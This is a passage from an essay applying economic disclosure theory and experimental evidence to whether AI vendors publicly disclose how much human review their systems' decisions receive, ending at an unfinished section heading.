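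Hotz and Xiao concede that full disclosure is also an equilibrium in their model, because A has to publish if buyers assume that undisclosed quality is low. Their result therefore shows only that unraveling can fail in such a market. They argue that a similar mechanism helps explain why industries fight disclosure laws that, on the classic theory, would hurt only the worst sellers. For instance, the National Restaurant Association strongly opposed compulsory hygiene grades in Los Angeles County in 1998. The association gave a different reason, that a letter grade oversimplifies and depends on an inspector's judgment, and both explanations may be true.

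### When the best firms do not need to boast

When the audience has another source of information, a firm with an excellent reputation may think that advertising its oversight would make it look insecure. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, call this countersignaling. In their example, job applicants decide whether to mention good grades. Applicants have low, medium or high productivity, worth 400, 700 and 900 to an employer, and there are as many low applicants as high ones. Grading is lenient, so the medium and high applicants both have good grades. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who praises the high applicants, criticizes the low ones and is equally likely to do either for a medium one.

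Suppose the employer believes that only medium applicants mention their grades, so anyone who mentions them earns 700. A medium applicant who kept quiet would be equally likely to be taken for high or low and would earn 650 on average, so medium applicants mention their grades. High applicants keep quiet and earn 900 because the boss will vouch for them. Low applicants also keep quiet, provided that the expected penalty for lying is at least 300. Applicants make the same choices if the boss misjudges a quarter of the high and low applicants, but high applicants then earn only 712.5 on average by keeping quiet, compared with 700 by mentioning their grades.

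In a 1995 experiment, Feltovich and colleagues found that people could learn to behave this way. Subjects in the high role often stayed silent when the other player had extra information about them, but almost never when the other player had none.

Lying is possible in that model, though costly. Harbaugh and To (2018), in *False Modesty*, show that countersignaling can also occur when disclosure is free and nobody can lie, as long as the message is crude. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a firm can show a badge if its quality is above 0.4. Each buyer has also heard something good or bad about the firm, and the chance of something good equals the firm's quality. If no firm shows the badge, buyers who have heard something good estimate its quality at 2/3, and the others estimate it at 1/3. A firm that only just qualifies for the badge can therefore expect an average estimate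 of about 0.47 if it stays silent. If buyers suspect that any firm showing the badge has only just qualified, they estimate its quality at 0.4, so even the weakest qualifying firm does better by staying silent, and better firms would lose more by showing the badge.

When the bar is 0.6, a firm that just clears it expects 0.53 from silence and 0.6 from the badge, so it shows the badge. Harbaugh and To proved that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if the standard is hard enough, if there are enough separate grades, or if buyers' initial expectations are low enough. They also counted how many professors at 26 economics departments in one American state used titles such as "Dr." on voicemail. At universities with doctoral programs, 6 of 128 used them, compared with 33 of 121 at other universities.

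Countersignaling is therefore a better explanation for leaving out a badge than for withholding a number. A bank with a long record of careful lending might drop "human in the loop" from its brochure because every startup prints it. It would have less reason to withhold a proven review rate of 80 percent, because no firm with a lower rate can match it. The theory also assumes that buyers learn something about oversight from other sources. Buyers are more likely to hear that a system is accurate or often breaks down than that someone reviewed its decisions, so they may learn little about human oversight from a firm's good reputation.

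Outside information can still discourage disclosure. *When Public Signals Backfire* reports a laboratory experiment in which the audience saw a public signal related to what the sender knew. Senders disclosed less as the signal became more favorable, and the audience's guesses about silent senders moved toward the signal. The audience could end up less informed than without the signal, and this loss was greatest when the signal was moderately reliable. Press coverage or third-party ratings of AI vendors could have a similar effect.

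### Selling to different buyers

One objection to models in which buyers disagree is that firms can choose their customers. For example, one firm can advertise "human-reviewed" decisions to buyers who value oversight while another advertises "instant" decisions to buyers who value speed.

Suppose that half of all buyers pay $1 for each percentage point of decisions a firm reviews, the other half pay $1 for each percentage point it leaves unreviewed, and each firm can sell to whichever half it likes. If no firm publishes its figure, each gets $50. The firm that reviews 80 percent of decisions can get $80 from the first group by publishing, and the firm that reviews 20 percent can get $80 from the second, so both publish. Once they have, the 60 and 40 percent firms would each get $50 by staying silent and $60 by publishing, so they publish too.

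If proof costs $15 per customer, the firms at 80 and 20 percent still publish and keep $65. The firms at 60 and 40 percent would keep only $45 by publishing, so they stay silent and take $50. Silence now implies a middling level of review, whereas in Bond and Zeng's model it implies an extreme one.

Segmentation works well for sales, where firms know a lot about their customers, but less well for audiences that a firm cannot choose. An advertisement for instant decisions also reaches regulators, and a lawyer may later read it to a jury. A firm can also sell services with more and less human review at different prices. The labels then show roughly how much review each service gets, but not how many decisions the firm leaves to AI overall.

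Hotz and Xiao's model complicates the answer, because in it the sorting of buyers makes silence profitable. Whether segmentation encourages firms to publish depends on how publishing affects competition. A firm with little review sets itself apart from its rivals when it publishes its figure to buyers in a hurry, while a firm with thorough review makes itself look more like a rival when it publishes to buyers who only want the minimum. Segmentation should therefore encourage firms to publish figures that set them apart and discourage them from publishing figures that make them look alike.

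### How to tell the models apart

The models predict different patterns of silence, and they also disagree about what would end it.

| Situation | Firms that publish | Firms that stay silent | What should bring out more figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers prefer speed | Those with less review | The one with the most | Nothing more is needed |
| Firms are unsure what the audience wants | Those in the middle | Those with very high or very low levels | Confidential disclosure to one audience |
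| Publishing would sharpen price competition | The firm whose regular buyers care most about oversight | Its rival, even if its level is high | A legal duty to publish, which may also lower prices |
| Reputation already speaks for the best | Those in the middle | The best and the worst | A harder standard, or exact figures instead of a badge |
| Firms sell to separate groups of buyers | Those at both ends first | Those in the middle, if proof is costly | Cheaper proof |

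Uncertain audiences and countersignaling produce the same pattern, so a survey of who publishes cannot distinguish them. Bond and Zeng cite research finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. But hardly any applicants prefer a badly ranked school, so reputation seems a better explanation than uncertainty about what applicants want. Bond and Zeng, like Harbaugh and To, also cite a study in which the best-rated restaurants were less likely to post their hygiene grades, and diners presumably agree that better hygiene is preferable.

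Buyers may disagree about human oversight more than they do about hygiene or school rankings, which makes Bond and Zeng's explanation more plausible here. A researcher could test it by comparing what AI vendors volunteer to individual customers in confidence with what they put on their websites. If vendors stay quiet because they are unsure what their audience wants, the confidential documents should contain review rates that the websites leave out, and the gap should be widest for vendors with very high or very low rates.

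## Tests of the prediction in laboratories and consumer markets

The models of silence discussed so far assume that buyers draw the right conclusion when a firm publishes nothing. Economists have tested this assumption since the 1980s. Some ran laboratory experiments, where they knew exactly what each silent player was hiding, while others studied markets for food, health insurance and films, where that is much harder to find out.

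### A secret number from 1 to 5

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple version of the disclosure game. One player, the sender, sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender can show the number to another player, the receiver, or show nothing, but cannot show a false number. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more the closer the guess is to the number, and senders earn more the higher the guess is. Showing the number is free, the receiver knows that the sender has a number, and both know that senders want high guesses. The only condition for unraveling left in doubt is that receivers draw the right conclusion from silence.

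In theory, every sender with a number above 1 shows it, and a receiver who sees nothing guesses 1. In practice, senders nearly always showed a 4 or a 5 and usually hid a 1 or a 2. Receivers who saw nothing guessed too high, which made hiding low numbers profitable. If the average guess after silence is 2.3, a sender gains by hiding a 2 but would lose by hiding a 3.

Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected the other side to do. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, and senders withheld more when they expected more generous guesses. Their withholding was therefore mostly a sensible response to receivers' mistakes.

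Jin and colleagues write in their VoxEU column that the mistake has two parts. Receivers misjudge which numbers senders hide, and even when they know this, they have trouble working out what silence means. Suppose a receiver knows that senders hide every 1 and 2 and half of the 3s. If ten numbers include two each of 1 to 5, the hidden ones are two 1s, two 2s and one 3, which average 1.8. A receiver who skips this arithmetic may well guess something nearer the middle of the scale. Jin and colleagues considered other explanations, including risk aversion, concern for the other player and random error, and found them less convincing.

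When receivers learned the true number after every round, they became more skeptical and senders disclosed more, which corrected much of the problem. The researchers admit that this is rarely a realistic policy, because somebody would have to tell every customer the truth after every purchase. They also tried telling receivers what share of senders had disclosed each number. In a column based on a 2015 version of the paper, they described this as effective, but a 2018 revision found no significant effect. An industry body could cheaply publish the share of AI vendors that disclose their oversight, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that to make customers more skeptical.

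*Complex Disclosure* (2022), a companion experiment by the same three researchers, made disclosure compulsory but let senders report their number either plainly or as a string of numbers that the receiver had to add up. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and they benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes. Requiring an AI vendor to publish its review rate would therefore not help much if the vendor could obscure the rate in a long, complicated report.

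### What a few naive buyers do to the market

A buyer who treats silence as average is naive in the sense used here. To see how much such buyers matter, suppose again that firms' values run evenly from 0 to 1 and that disclosure is free. A share n of buyers pay a silent firm 1/2, whatever the other firms do. The rest reason correctly, so if all firms below the threshold T are silent, they pay T/2. A silent firm's average payment is then

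n/2 + (1 − n)T/2

A firm exactly at the threshold earns the same by publishing, so this equals T. Multiplying by two gives n + (1 − n)T = 2T, and the solution is

T = n/(1 + n)

If half of buyers are naive, the threshold is 1/3, so the bottom third of firms stay silent. The table applies the formula to firms whose people review from 0 to 100 percent of an AI's decisions.

| Share of buyers who are naive | Firms that stay silent | Average review rate of silent firms | Naive buyers' estimate |
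|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Below 9 percent | About 5 percent | 50 percent |
| 25 percent | Below 20 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| 50 percent | Below 33 percent | About 17 percent | 50 percent |
| 100 percent | Below 50 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent |

Only the naive buyers lose from their mistake, and the mistake is largest when few buyers are naive. If one buyer in ten is naive, only the very worst firms hide their level of oversight, yet the naive buyers believe these firms review half of their decisions.

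In the four-firm example, the 20 percent firm originally earned $20 whether or not it published. If two buyers in five are naive, it earns $32 on average by staying silent, because naive buyers pay $50 and the others pay $20. The 40 percent firm still publishes, and would stay silent only if more than half of the buyers were naive.

This calculation assumes that each buyer pays what they think the service is worth. If a firm has to charge everyone the same price, the skeptical buyers partly protect the naive ones. The 20 percent firm could charge $50 and sell only to naive buyers, or charge $20 and sell to everybody. The higher price earns more only if more than 40 percent of buyers are naive. Below that share, a silent firm charges what skeptical buyers will pay, and naive buyers also get a fair price. Many AI vendors negotiate each contract separately, so their naive customers would lack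 this protection.

The earlier model, in which some firms do not know their own figure, also gave a threshold of one third when three firms in four knew it. In both cases the worst firms stay silent, so counting them will not show an outsider which explanation is right. Buyers in the earlier model were right about silent firms on average, while naive buyers are too optimistic about them. Laboratory experiments are useful here because researchers can compare each buyer's guess with the hidden number.

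### Experiments that support the theory

Some laboratory tests have come out much closer to the prediction. In *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions* (1989), Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey set up small markets in which sellers knew an item's quality and could either reveal it to bidders or sell without disclosing it. A model in which bidders assume the worst about undisclosed items predicted behavior well. Bidders did not assume the worst at first, but the market unraveled toward the predicted outcome over time, and by the end the items mostly went to the bidders who valued them most.

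*Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games* (Li and Schipper, 2020) found even stronger support in an experiment with 372 participants at the University of California, Davis. Each played 30 rounds with changing partners, sometimes as seller and sometimes as buyer. The seller had a product of quality 1 to 4 and sent the buyer a message listing possible qualities. The list had to include the true one, so a seller with quality 2 could say "2", "2 or 3" or "1, 2, 3 or 4". The buyer then bought between one and four units. The seller earned $4 for each unit, and the buyer did best by buying as many units as the quality number.

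Li and Schipper counted a round as unraveling if the true quality was the lowest one in the message and the buyer bought exactly that many units. In sessions with four qualities throughout, this happened in 75.7 percent of rounds, compared with the 11.7 percent expected if everyone had acted at random. Other participants played 15 rounds with only two qualities, where the rate was 73.1 percent, and then 15 with four, where it was 68.9 percent. The simpler game did not prepare people for the harder one, although the researchers had expected it to.

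Sellers could gain by fooling buyers. A buyer who took "1, 2, 3 or 4" to mean that all four qualities were equally likely would do best by buying two units. If the quality was 1, the buyer would earn $8 instead of $14, and the seller would earn $8 instead of $4. But buyers mostly resisted, and their purchases matched the theory 99 percent of the time for the clearest messages and 59 percent of the time for the vaguest.

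Feedback is probably one reason these buyers did so much better than the receivers in the secret-number game. After each round, Li and Schipper told buyers what they had earned, and in their payoff table no two qualities give the same earnings for a given purchase. A buyer who bought two units and earned $8 could therefore tell from the table that the quality had been 1. In effect, every buyer received the round-by-round feedback that Jin and colleagues had found to work. Feedback cannot be the whole reason, because Li and Schipper found only weak evidence that participants learned over time.

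The form of the message may also have helped. A seller who wanted to hide a quality of 1 still had to send a message with a 1 in it, a reminder that silence would not have given buyers. This suggests that a standard AI disclosure form with a space for "share of decisions reviewed by a person", which a vendor must either fill in or visibly leave blank, should make buyers more skeptical than a brochure that never raises the subject.

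### Whether sellers or buyers are at fault

Experimenters disagree about which side stops unraveling. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann point to the people holding the information. The player with the best news can disclose without thinking about anyone else, but a player with poor news has to predict what the others will do. In an experiment they published in 2015, players were less likely to reveal their information when the decision took more steps of reasoning. Among the four firms, the 40 percent firm would be the most likely to stay silent by mistake.

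Li and Schipper's results fit this too. The share of sellers whose message matched the theory rose with quality, from 35 percent to 88 percent, and the highest-quality sellers need the fewest steps of reasoning. Participants who scored higher on a test of abstract puzzles also reasoned further, although the effect was small.

*Limits of Unraveling*, Brendel's review of laboratory and field studies, instead attributes incomplete disclosure to buyers' mistakes. It concludes that buyers systematically fail to read silence as a sign of poor quality, especially in more complicated markets, while sellers mostly respond rationally to what buyers do. This explanation seems to fit companies better. A firm that sells AI services can hire people to work out how customers react to its brochures, and it will find out from its sales if they are wrong. A customer who overestimates a vendor's human oversight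 usually gets no such correction.

Buyers' mistakes may also depend on what they would like to believe. One experiment varied whether the hidden information reflected on the receivers themselves, and receivers were significantly less skeptical when skepticism would have led them to think worse of themselves. A manager who has already persuaded colleagues to buy an AI system may be similarly slow to ask why its vendor says nothing about human review.

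Skepticism can fail even in careful readers when people disagree about what counts as good news. Hagenbach and Perez (2018), in *Communication with evidence in the lab*, tested a range of disclosure games and diagrammed each one, with arrows showing which types of sender would like to pass for which others. In the standard game, every type wants to pass for a better one, so the arrows never form a loop. A receiver can then treat a vague message as coming from the type with the most to hide. Receivers did better in games without a loop, and senders did better in games with one. Senders whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed fully, and others were vague.

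Firms' incentives to misstate their level of human oversight could form a loop. Suppose a firm that reviews 20 percent of decisions wants customers to think it reviews 50 percent, a firm that reviews 50 percent wants to be seen as reviewing 80 percent, and a firm that reviews 80 percent wants investors to think it has cut its staff and reviews only 20 percent. A vague statement could then come from any of the three, and readers would have no obvious worst case to assume.

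### Choosing the best figures

Most of these experiments gave the sender one fact to show or hide, but a real firm has many. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to address this difference, based on the version of Milgrom's persuasion game in which the audience can absorb only some of the data.

In an experiment by Farina and colleagues, a sender sees a hidden value and one or more pieces of informative but imprecise evidence about it. The sender can show a limited number of pieces and cannot fake any. The receiver then tries to guess the value, while the sender wants the guess to be as high as possible. The sender could show either one piece or three, and had either that same number, 10, or 50 to choose from, which made six versions of the game.

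When senders could show all their evidence, they often hid the unfavorable parts, as in earlier experiments. When they had more evidence than they could show, hiding nearly disappeared because they almost always had something good to show, and they picked the most flattering pieces. Receivers grew more skeptical as the pool of evidence grew, as the theory predicts, but not skeptical enough. Their mistakes were about as large for hand-picked evidence as for hidden evidence, but hand-picking was far more common, so it harmed receivers more overall.

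Suppose a vendor runs the same AI product for many clients, and the share of outputs that humans review is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across sites. If the vendor has only one site to report, the published figure averages 50 percent. If it can report the best of 10 sites, the average rises to 91 percent, and with 50 sites it rises to 98 percent. A reader who does not know how many sites the vendor chose from therefore learns almost nothing about the typical client.

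In their experiment, Farina and colleagues fixed the size of the evidence pool and let receivers know it, so that any errors would come from how people read selected evidence and not from wrong guesses about how much evidence there was. Buyers of AI services generally do not know the size of the pool, so their mistakes are probably larger.

In every version, most senders played close to the predicted strategy, but a minority held back flattering evidence when they knew the hidden value was low. The researchers call these senders deception averse. Because of them, disclosures were more informative than the theory predicts, especially when the pool was large. Some people inside AI companies presumably feel the same reluctance to mislead, although a press office may override it before the company publishes anything.

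Farina and colleagues find that requiring senders to show the full number of pieces of evidence would accomplish little when they have plenty to choose from, because they already do. Even without selection, the rule has mixed effects in their simulations, because the honest minority sometimes uses silence to tell the truth. A law that made AI vendors publish three oversight figures would run into the first problem if vendors chose the figures, but not if the law named them.

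### Salad dressing and restaurant hygiene

Food labels provided an early test outside the laboratory. American food companies could choose whether to print a nutrition label on most products until 1994, when the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made labels compulsory. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used checkout records from New York supermarkets to compare sales of salad dressing before and after the change. Before it, all the low-fat dressings carried a label, while most of the fattiest ones did not. The unlabeled dressings varied considerably in fat content, so voluntary disclosure had stopped short of the full disclosure that the theory predicts. After labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of the market.

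This is often taken as proof that shoppers were naive about missing labels, but the fattiest dressings could also have lost ground if shoppers were skeptical. In the earlier example where proof costs $15 per customer, the 40 and 20 percent firms stay silent and skeptical buyers pay each of them $30. If a law reveals both figures, the 20 percent firm's price falls to $20 and the other's rises to $40, so the worst firm loses even though buyers were right on average. Naive buyers would have paid each firm $50, so both would lose when the figures were revealed. Telling the two accounts apart therefore requires knowing whether the unlabeled dressings lost ground as a group, because a loss among only the fattiest is consistent with either.

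Firms could prove fat content cheaply, so the prediction most likely failed because shoppers did not notice when the information was missing or did not work out what its absence implied. Taste may also have mattered, because fat makes dressing taste better and some shoppers were not looking for less of it. The study covers only one product before and after one date, which makes it hard to separate the law's effect from that of other information about fat that shoppers were getting at the time.

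Restaurant hygiene is closer to human oversight, because diners cannot see the kitchen. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens, and within weeks the county decided to issue letter grades for restaurants to display. An A meant an inspection score of at least 90 out of 100. Each city in the county chose whether to make display compulsory. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose whether display was compulsory or voluntary. Diners also responded, with revenue rising by about 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and falling by about 1 percent at those with a C.

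The same study's most famous finding, that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent, has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, which made the following years look good by comparison. Neighboring counties that never changed their grading saw the same apparent improvement. The evidence that diners and restaurants responded to the grades does not depend on the hospital data, but it is a weaker case for disclosure than the one policymakers cited for years.

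Restaurants had inspection results long before 1998, but hardly any advertised them. The county had to turn the results into a simple letter grade, and a television program had to make diners care. This again suggests that restaurants stayed silent because their audience paid little attention, and also because there was no common format. The program also makes it harder to attribute cleaner restaurants to the grade cards alone, since restaurants might have cleaned up after the broadcast anyway.

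In 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced restaurant grades and let each restaurant choose whether the county posted its grade online, which was close to a pure test of voluntary disclosure. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2018) studied inspections from 2007 to 2013 and found that only 58 percent of those after the change led to a posted grade. Worse results were generally less likely to be posted, as unraveling predicts. Within the A grade, however, the cleanest restaurants disclosed less often than those that had barely earned an A.

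The researchers attribute this to countersignaling, in which the best sellers stay quiet because buyers already know their reputation. Two of the prediction's conditions did not hold in this case. Diners had other information, and the grade was too coarse to separate an excellent A from a marginal one. The inspection records show who disclosed but not why, so the explanation rests on ruling out alternatives, such as that a well-known restaurant might not have bothered to disclose.

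The county had already inspected the kitchen, computed the score and set up the website, so the restaurant only had to agree to disclosure. Restaurants declined 42 percent of the time.

### Health plans and films

Since 1991, health maintenance organizations, American insurers that provide care through their own networks of doctors, have been able to have their quality assessed by a nonprofit, the National Committee for Quality Assurance. Many did not take part. Jin (2005), in *Competition and Disclosure Incentives*, found that between 1991 and 1998 plans used disclosure to set themselves apart from rivals, and that they disclosed less often on average in highly competitive markets.

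This fits Hotz and Xiao's argument that firms keep quiet when publishing would make them look alike and start a price war. It weakens the hope that competition among AI vendors will reveal how much human oversight they keep. The assumption that rival sellers do not react to each other seems to have failed. Assessment was also expensive, which may explain part of the pattern. A more serious problem is that researchers cannot see the quality of plans that never took part, so they cannot check whether those plans were hiding poor quality.

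Health plans that stopped disclosing their quality scores are easier to study than those that never disclosed, because their earlier scores are on record. McCormick and colleagues (2002), in *Relationship Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMOs' Subsequent Public Disclosure of Quality-of-Care Scores*, found that plans with poor scores one year were much more likely than plans with good scores to stop publishing them the next. A company that stops publishing a figure therefore reveals more than one that never published it, provided its audience remembers the earlier figure.

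Films give the clearest evidence outside the laboratory that audiences misread silence. Studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, but sometimes they withhold it, a practice known as a cold opening. Moviegoers who followed the reasoning of unraveling would conclude that a withheld film is bad. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films. Those that opened cold earned 10 to 30 percent more at the United States box office than comparable films, and fans who saw them tended to be disappointed. An earlier version of the paper found no such gain in foreign markets or DVD sales, where audiences could generally read reviews first.

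Audiences' disappointment rules out the innocent explanation that fans liked what the critics would have disliked. The design still has a gap because studios choose which films to withhold from critics, and they may pick ones with a star or premise that would have sold tickets anyway. The researchers can adjust only for the features they can measure.

If withholding a bad film from critics raises its revenue by at least a tenth, studios should withhold nearly all their bad films, yet they showed most films to critics first. The researchers suggest that studios overestimated how suspicious moviegoers would be of a withheld film. Senders in the secret-number game, by contrast, judged their audience accurately. Like the studios, some AI vendors may publish more than they need to because they expect customers to be suspicious.

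### Company forecasts

Silence about earnings forecasts seems to have a different cause. Accounting researchers fitted the model of firms that may have nothing to disclose to quarterly forecasts by American company managers. They estimated that in 30 to 46 percent of quarters, the manager could not or would not forecast for reasons unrelated to whether the news was good. In the remaining quarters, managers strategically withheld a forecast 4.3 to 20.7 percent of the time. These ranges imply that strategic silence accounts for roughly a twentieth to a third of quarters without a forecast.

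The researchers estimate that managers would issue only 2.6 to 13.5 percent more forecasts if strategic silence disappeared. For between a third and two thirds of the companies in their sample, they rejected the hypothesis that the manager was reporting strategically.

Investors did not know whether a firm was able to disclose, so that condition of the theory failed here. If they had treated every missing forecast as a sign of bad news, they would have been wrong most of the time. But the estimates depend on the model, which attributes any silence it cannot explain by bad news to an outside obstacle. The earlier study of forecasts by Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu explained the same kind of data by costs that vary widely between firms. In neither case do researchers observe the obstacle. Firms also issue forecasts repeatedly to professional investors who know them well, so it is unsurprising that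 they fairly rarely use silence to deceive.

### How closely these markets resemble AI oversight

These studies tested disclosure where it should be easiest. Fat is measured in grams, inspectors score kitchens out of 100, and next quarter's earnings eventually appear in the accounts. In most of the studies, people also agreed on whether more or less was better. Human oversight has no single agreed measure, and part of the audience may want less of it. Restaurants left 42 percent of their grades unposted even though inspectors had already produced them, so it would be surprising if AI vendors, who would have to create the measure themselves, voluntarily disclosed at a higher rate.

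There is somewhat more reason for hope about AI because some of its buyers have more at stake than students guessing numbers or people choosing a film. A hospital that spends millions on a diagnostic system can ask how much of the system's output people check, write the answer into the contract and decline to buy if the vendor refuses. Such a buyer is more like the bidders in the blind-bidding experiment, who learned to assume the worst. Patients and loan applicants are in the position of the receivers in the secret-number game, except that they often do not choose the vendor and may not know that there is one.

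Feedback is the largest difference between the two groups, and the experiments suggest it matters a lot. The receivers in the secret-number game became skeptical once they saw the true number after every guess. Moviegoers also learn a film's quality within two hours, although the lesson may not carry over to the next film. People whose insurance claim is rejected by an AI system can see the decision, but they can't tell from the letter whether an employee looked at it for ten minutes or not at all. Most of them will never find out, because that would take an audit, a leak or a lawsuit.

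## Experiments on whether customers value human oversight

Unraveling begins only if the firm with the most human oversight expects to gain by publishing how much it has, and that depends on what its customers want. Researchers have asked job applicants, patients, bank customers and others to choose between services with more and less human involvement. People seem to favor human oversight more strongly in hypothetical choices than in real ones.

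### Imagined choices about who decides

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between hypothetical options whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, used this method with 1,919 American job seekers. Each respondent chose between two hiring systems eight times. The systems differed in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and protections such as a right of appeal. Respondents were 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to choose a system with a human decision-maker than one in which AI decided alone. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 percent to 10 percent had a similar effect, 28.5 points.

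Applicants clearly did not value having a human more when the AI made more mistakes. The human was worth 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified applicants and 23.9 points when it wrongly rejected 30 percent, though this drop did not hold up in both of the statistical models that Wang and colleagues tried. This suggests that applicants did not want a human mainly to catch the AI's mistakes, so a vendor can't expect a good accuracy figure to stop them from asking who decides.

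Respondents cared much less about how thorough the human role was. In one version, the AI made suggestions and a human decided. In another, the AI screened applicants first and a human chose only among those who passed, so nobody looked at the people the AI had rejected. Respondents preferred the fuller version by only 3 points, so about nine-tenths of the gain came from having a human decide at all. In the four-firm example, by contrast, buyers pay as much for an increase from 20 to 40 percent review as for one from 60 to 80 percent. If real buyers pay mostly for the presence of a human, the 20 percent firm can truthfully advertise that people review its AI's decisions and collect most of the premium, and the 80 percent firm gains little by publishing its number.

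Patients also prefer to have a clinician present, but accuracy can matter more to them. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI system diagnoses a rash from a photograph. Respondents were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. They were 32.5 points more likely to choose one if the AI outperformed specialists than if it did worse than a general practitioner. The clinician's presence is a rough measure of oversight, because respondents were not told what the clinician would do.

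In the same survey, some descriptions said the AI's training data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people, while others said "No information received". Respondents rated the two alike. They may have assumed the worst about the missing information, as unraveling requires, or they may not have minded the skewed data. The first is more likely, because they preferred AI trained on representative data by 11.9 points. But the survey gave the missing information its own row in a table, which a company's website would not do.

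Few patients seem to want AI out of medicine. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, found nine studies that compared care by AI, by physicians and by physicians using AI, and most patients preferred physicians using AI. In one study, 166 of 199 patients chose AI-assisted screening over screening by a physician or AI alone. These patients are like the buyers in the earlier model who want a moderate amount of review. They would see a very low oversight figure as bad news, but they might take a figure of 100 percent only as a sign that the clinic does not trust its software.

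Opinion may also shift over time. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey about who should make decisions such as medical diagnoses and prisoner releases. In the later wave, far fewer people wanted AI to decide with a human only able to intervene. Hiring was the only exception, with support rising from 17.7 to 20.1 percent.

### What women would accept for a faster mammogram

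Several countries have two specialists read each mammogram, which is expensive when specialists are scarce. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked 802 Australians eligible for screening to choose between programs that used AI in different ways. Screening is free in Australia, so the researchers measured the value of human readers in waiting time instead of money.

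The study divided the weight that respondents gave to each role for AI by the weight they gave to one day of waiting, to find how much sooner results would have to come for respondents to accept that role. Replacing one of the two readers with AI had a weight of −0.300, and each day of waiting had a weight of −0.030, so respondents would accept the change if their results came 10 days sooner. If AI sorted the mammograms and specialists looked only at those that were not very low risk, results would have to come 21 days sooner. For AI alone, the figure is almost 40 days. Results currently take about two weeks, so no program could be 21 days faster, and the average respondent would not accept AI sorting for speed alone.

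Accuracy could make up for some of the loss. Respondents gave a weight of 0.022 to each additional percentage point of radiologists that the AI outperformed. That share would have to rise by about 14 points to offset replacing one reader and by 52 points to offset replacing both. The survey's AI systems already outperformed at least 75 percent of radiologists, so no remaining improvement could make the average respondent accept AI alone.

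The average doesn't show how sharply respondents disagreed, however. Pearce and colleagues found that 42 percent were strongly against AI and another 18 percent were concerned about it. The remaining 40 percent cared most about accuracy and showed no clear objection even to AI reading mammograms alone. Studies that report only an average, including most of the conjoint experiments, therefore can't show whether buyers agree on a ranking. Wang and colleagues note that an average effect can even point the opposite way from what the majority prefers if the minority feels strongly enough.

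Only 21 percent of the Australian respondents knew that two radiologists currently read each mammogram, although two-thirds had been screened. If the program dropped one reader without announcing it, most of its patients would not know there had been two.

### Real choices

The largest test of real behavior was in recruitment. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a company that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those who had the choice, 78 percent chose the AI. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, though they found the AI less natural. After AI interviews, 3.3 percent reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0 percent after human interviews.

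A human recruiter still reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision, and the applicants knew this. The result is compatible with what American job seekers told Wang and colleagues, because someone can want a machine to ask the questions and a person to judge the answers. It does cast doubt on surveys that ask about AI in general. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that Wang and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. Differences between countries may explain some of the gap, but an applicant who needs the job also has more reason to tolerate the process than a survey respondent does.

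In another hiring experiment, *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of the applicants invited to an AI interview completed it. This may not contradict the 78 percent figure, because the low rate could reflect reluctance to do an extra task, whether a person or an AI asks the questions. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and applicants in the comparison group did not have to do one at all.

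People who say they want human oversight may still choose an algorithm over a person. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, paid 292 people in Switzerland to predict American students' results on a math test. Participants could get an estimate from an algorithm or from another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Yet the vast majority said that a human should almost always monitor algorithmic decisions.

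In that experiment, the customers themselves provided the oversight. This suggests that a vendor could satisfy some demand for oversight with an override button instead of a staff of reviewers. But participants made the predictions less accurate when they adjusted them, and they were less likely to correct the estimates with the largest errors.

Customers have paid more for rides with less visible human involvement. According to In Business Phoenix's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*, a 2025 study by Obi, an app that compares ride prices, found that rides in Waymo's driverless cars cost 41 percent more on average than rides with Lyft. Of those who had tried Waymo, 70 percent preferred it to Lyft or Uber. In a later survey, Obi found a median fare of $17.25 for Waymo and $7.39 for Tesla's robotaxis, which still carried a human safety driver. Tesla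 may have set low prices to attract riders, so the difference does not measure what a safety driver is worth. Riders who enjoy having the car to themselves may still want someone to monitor it remotely.

### A banker's name and a label

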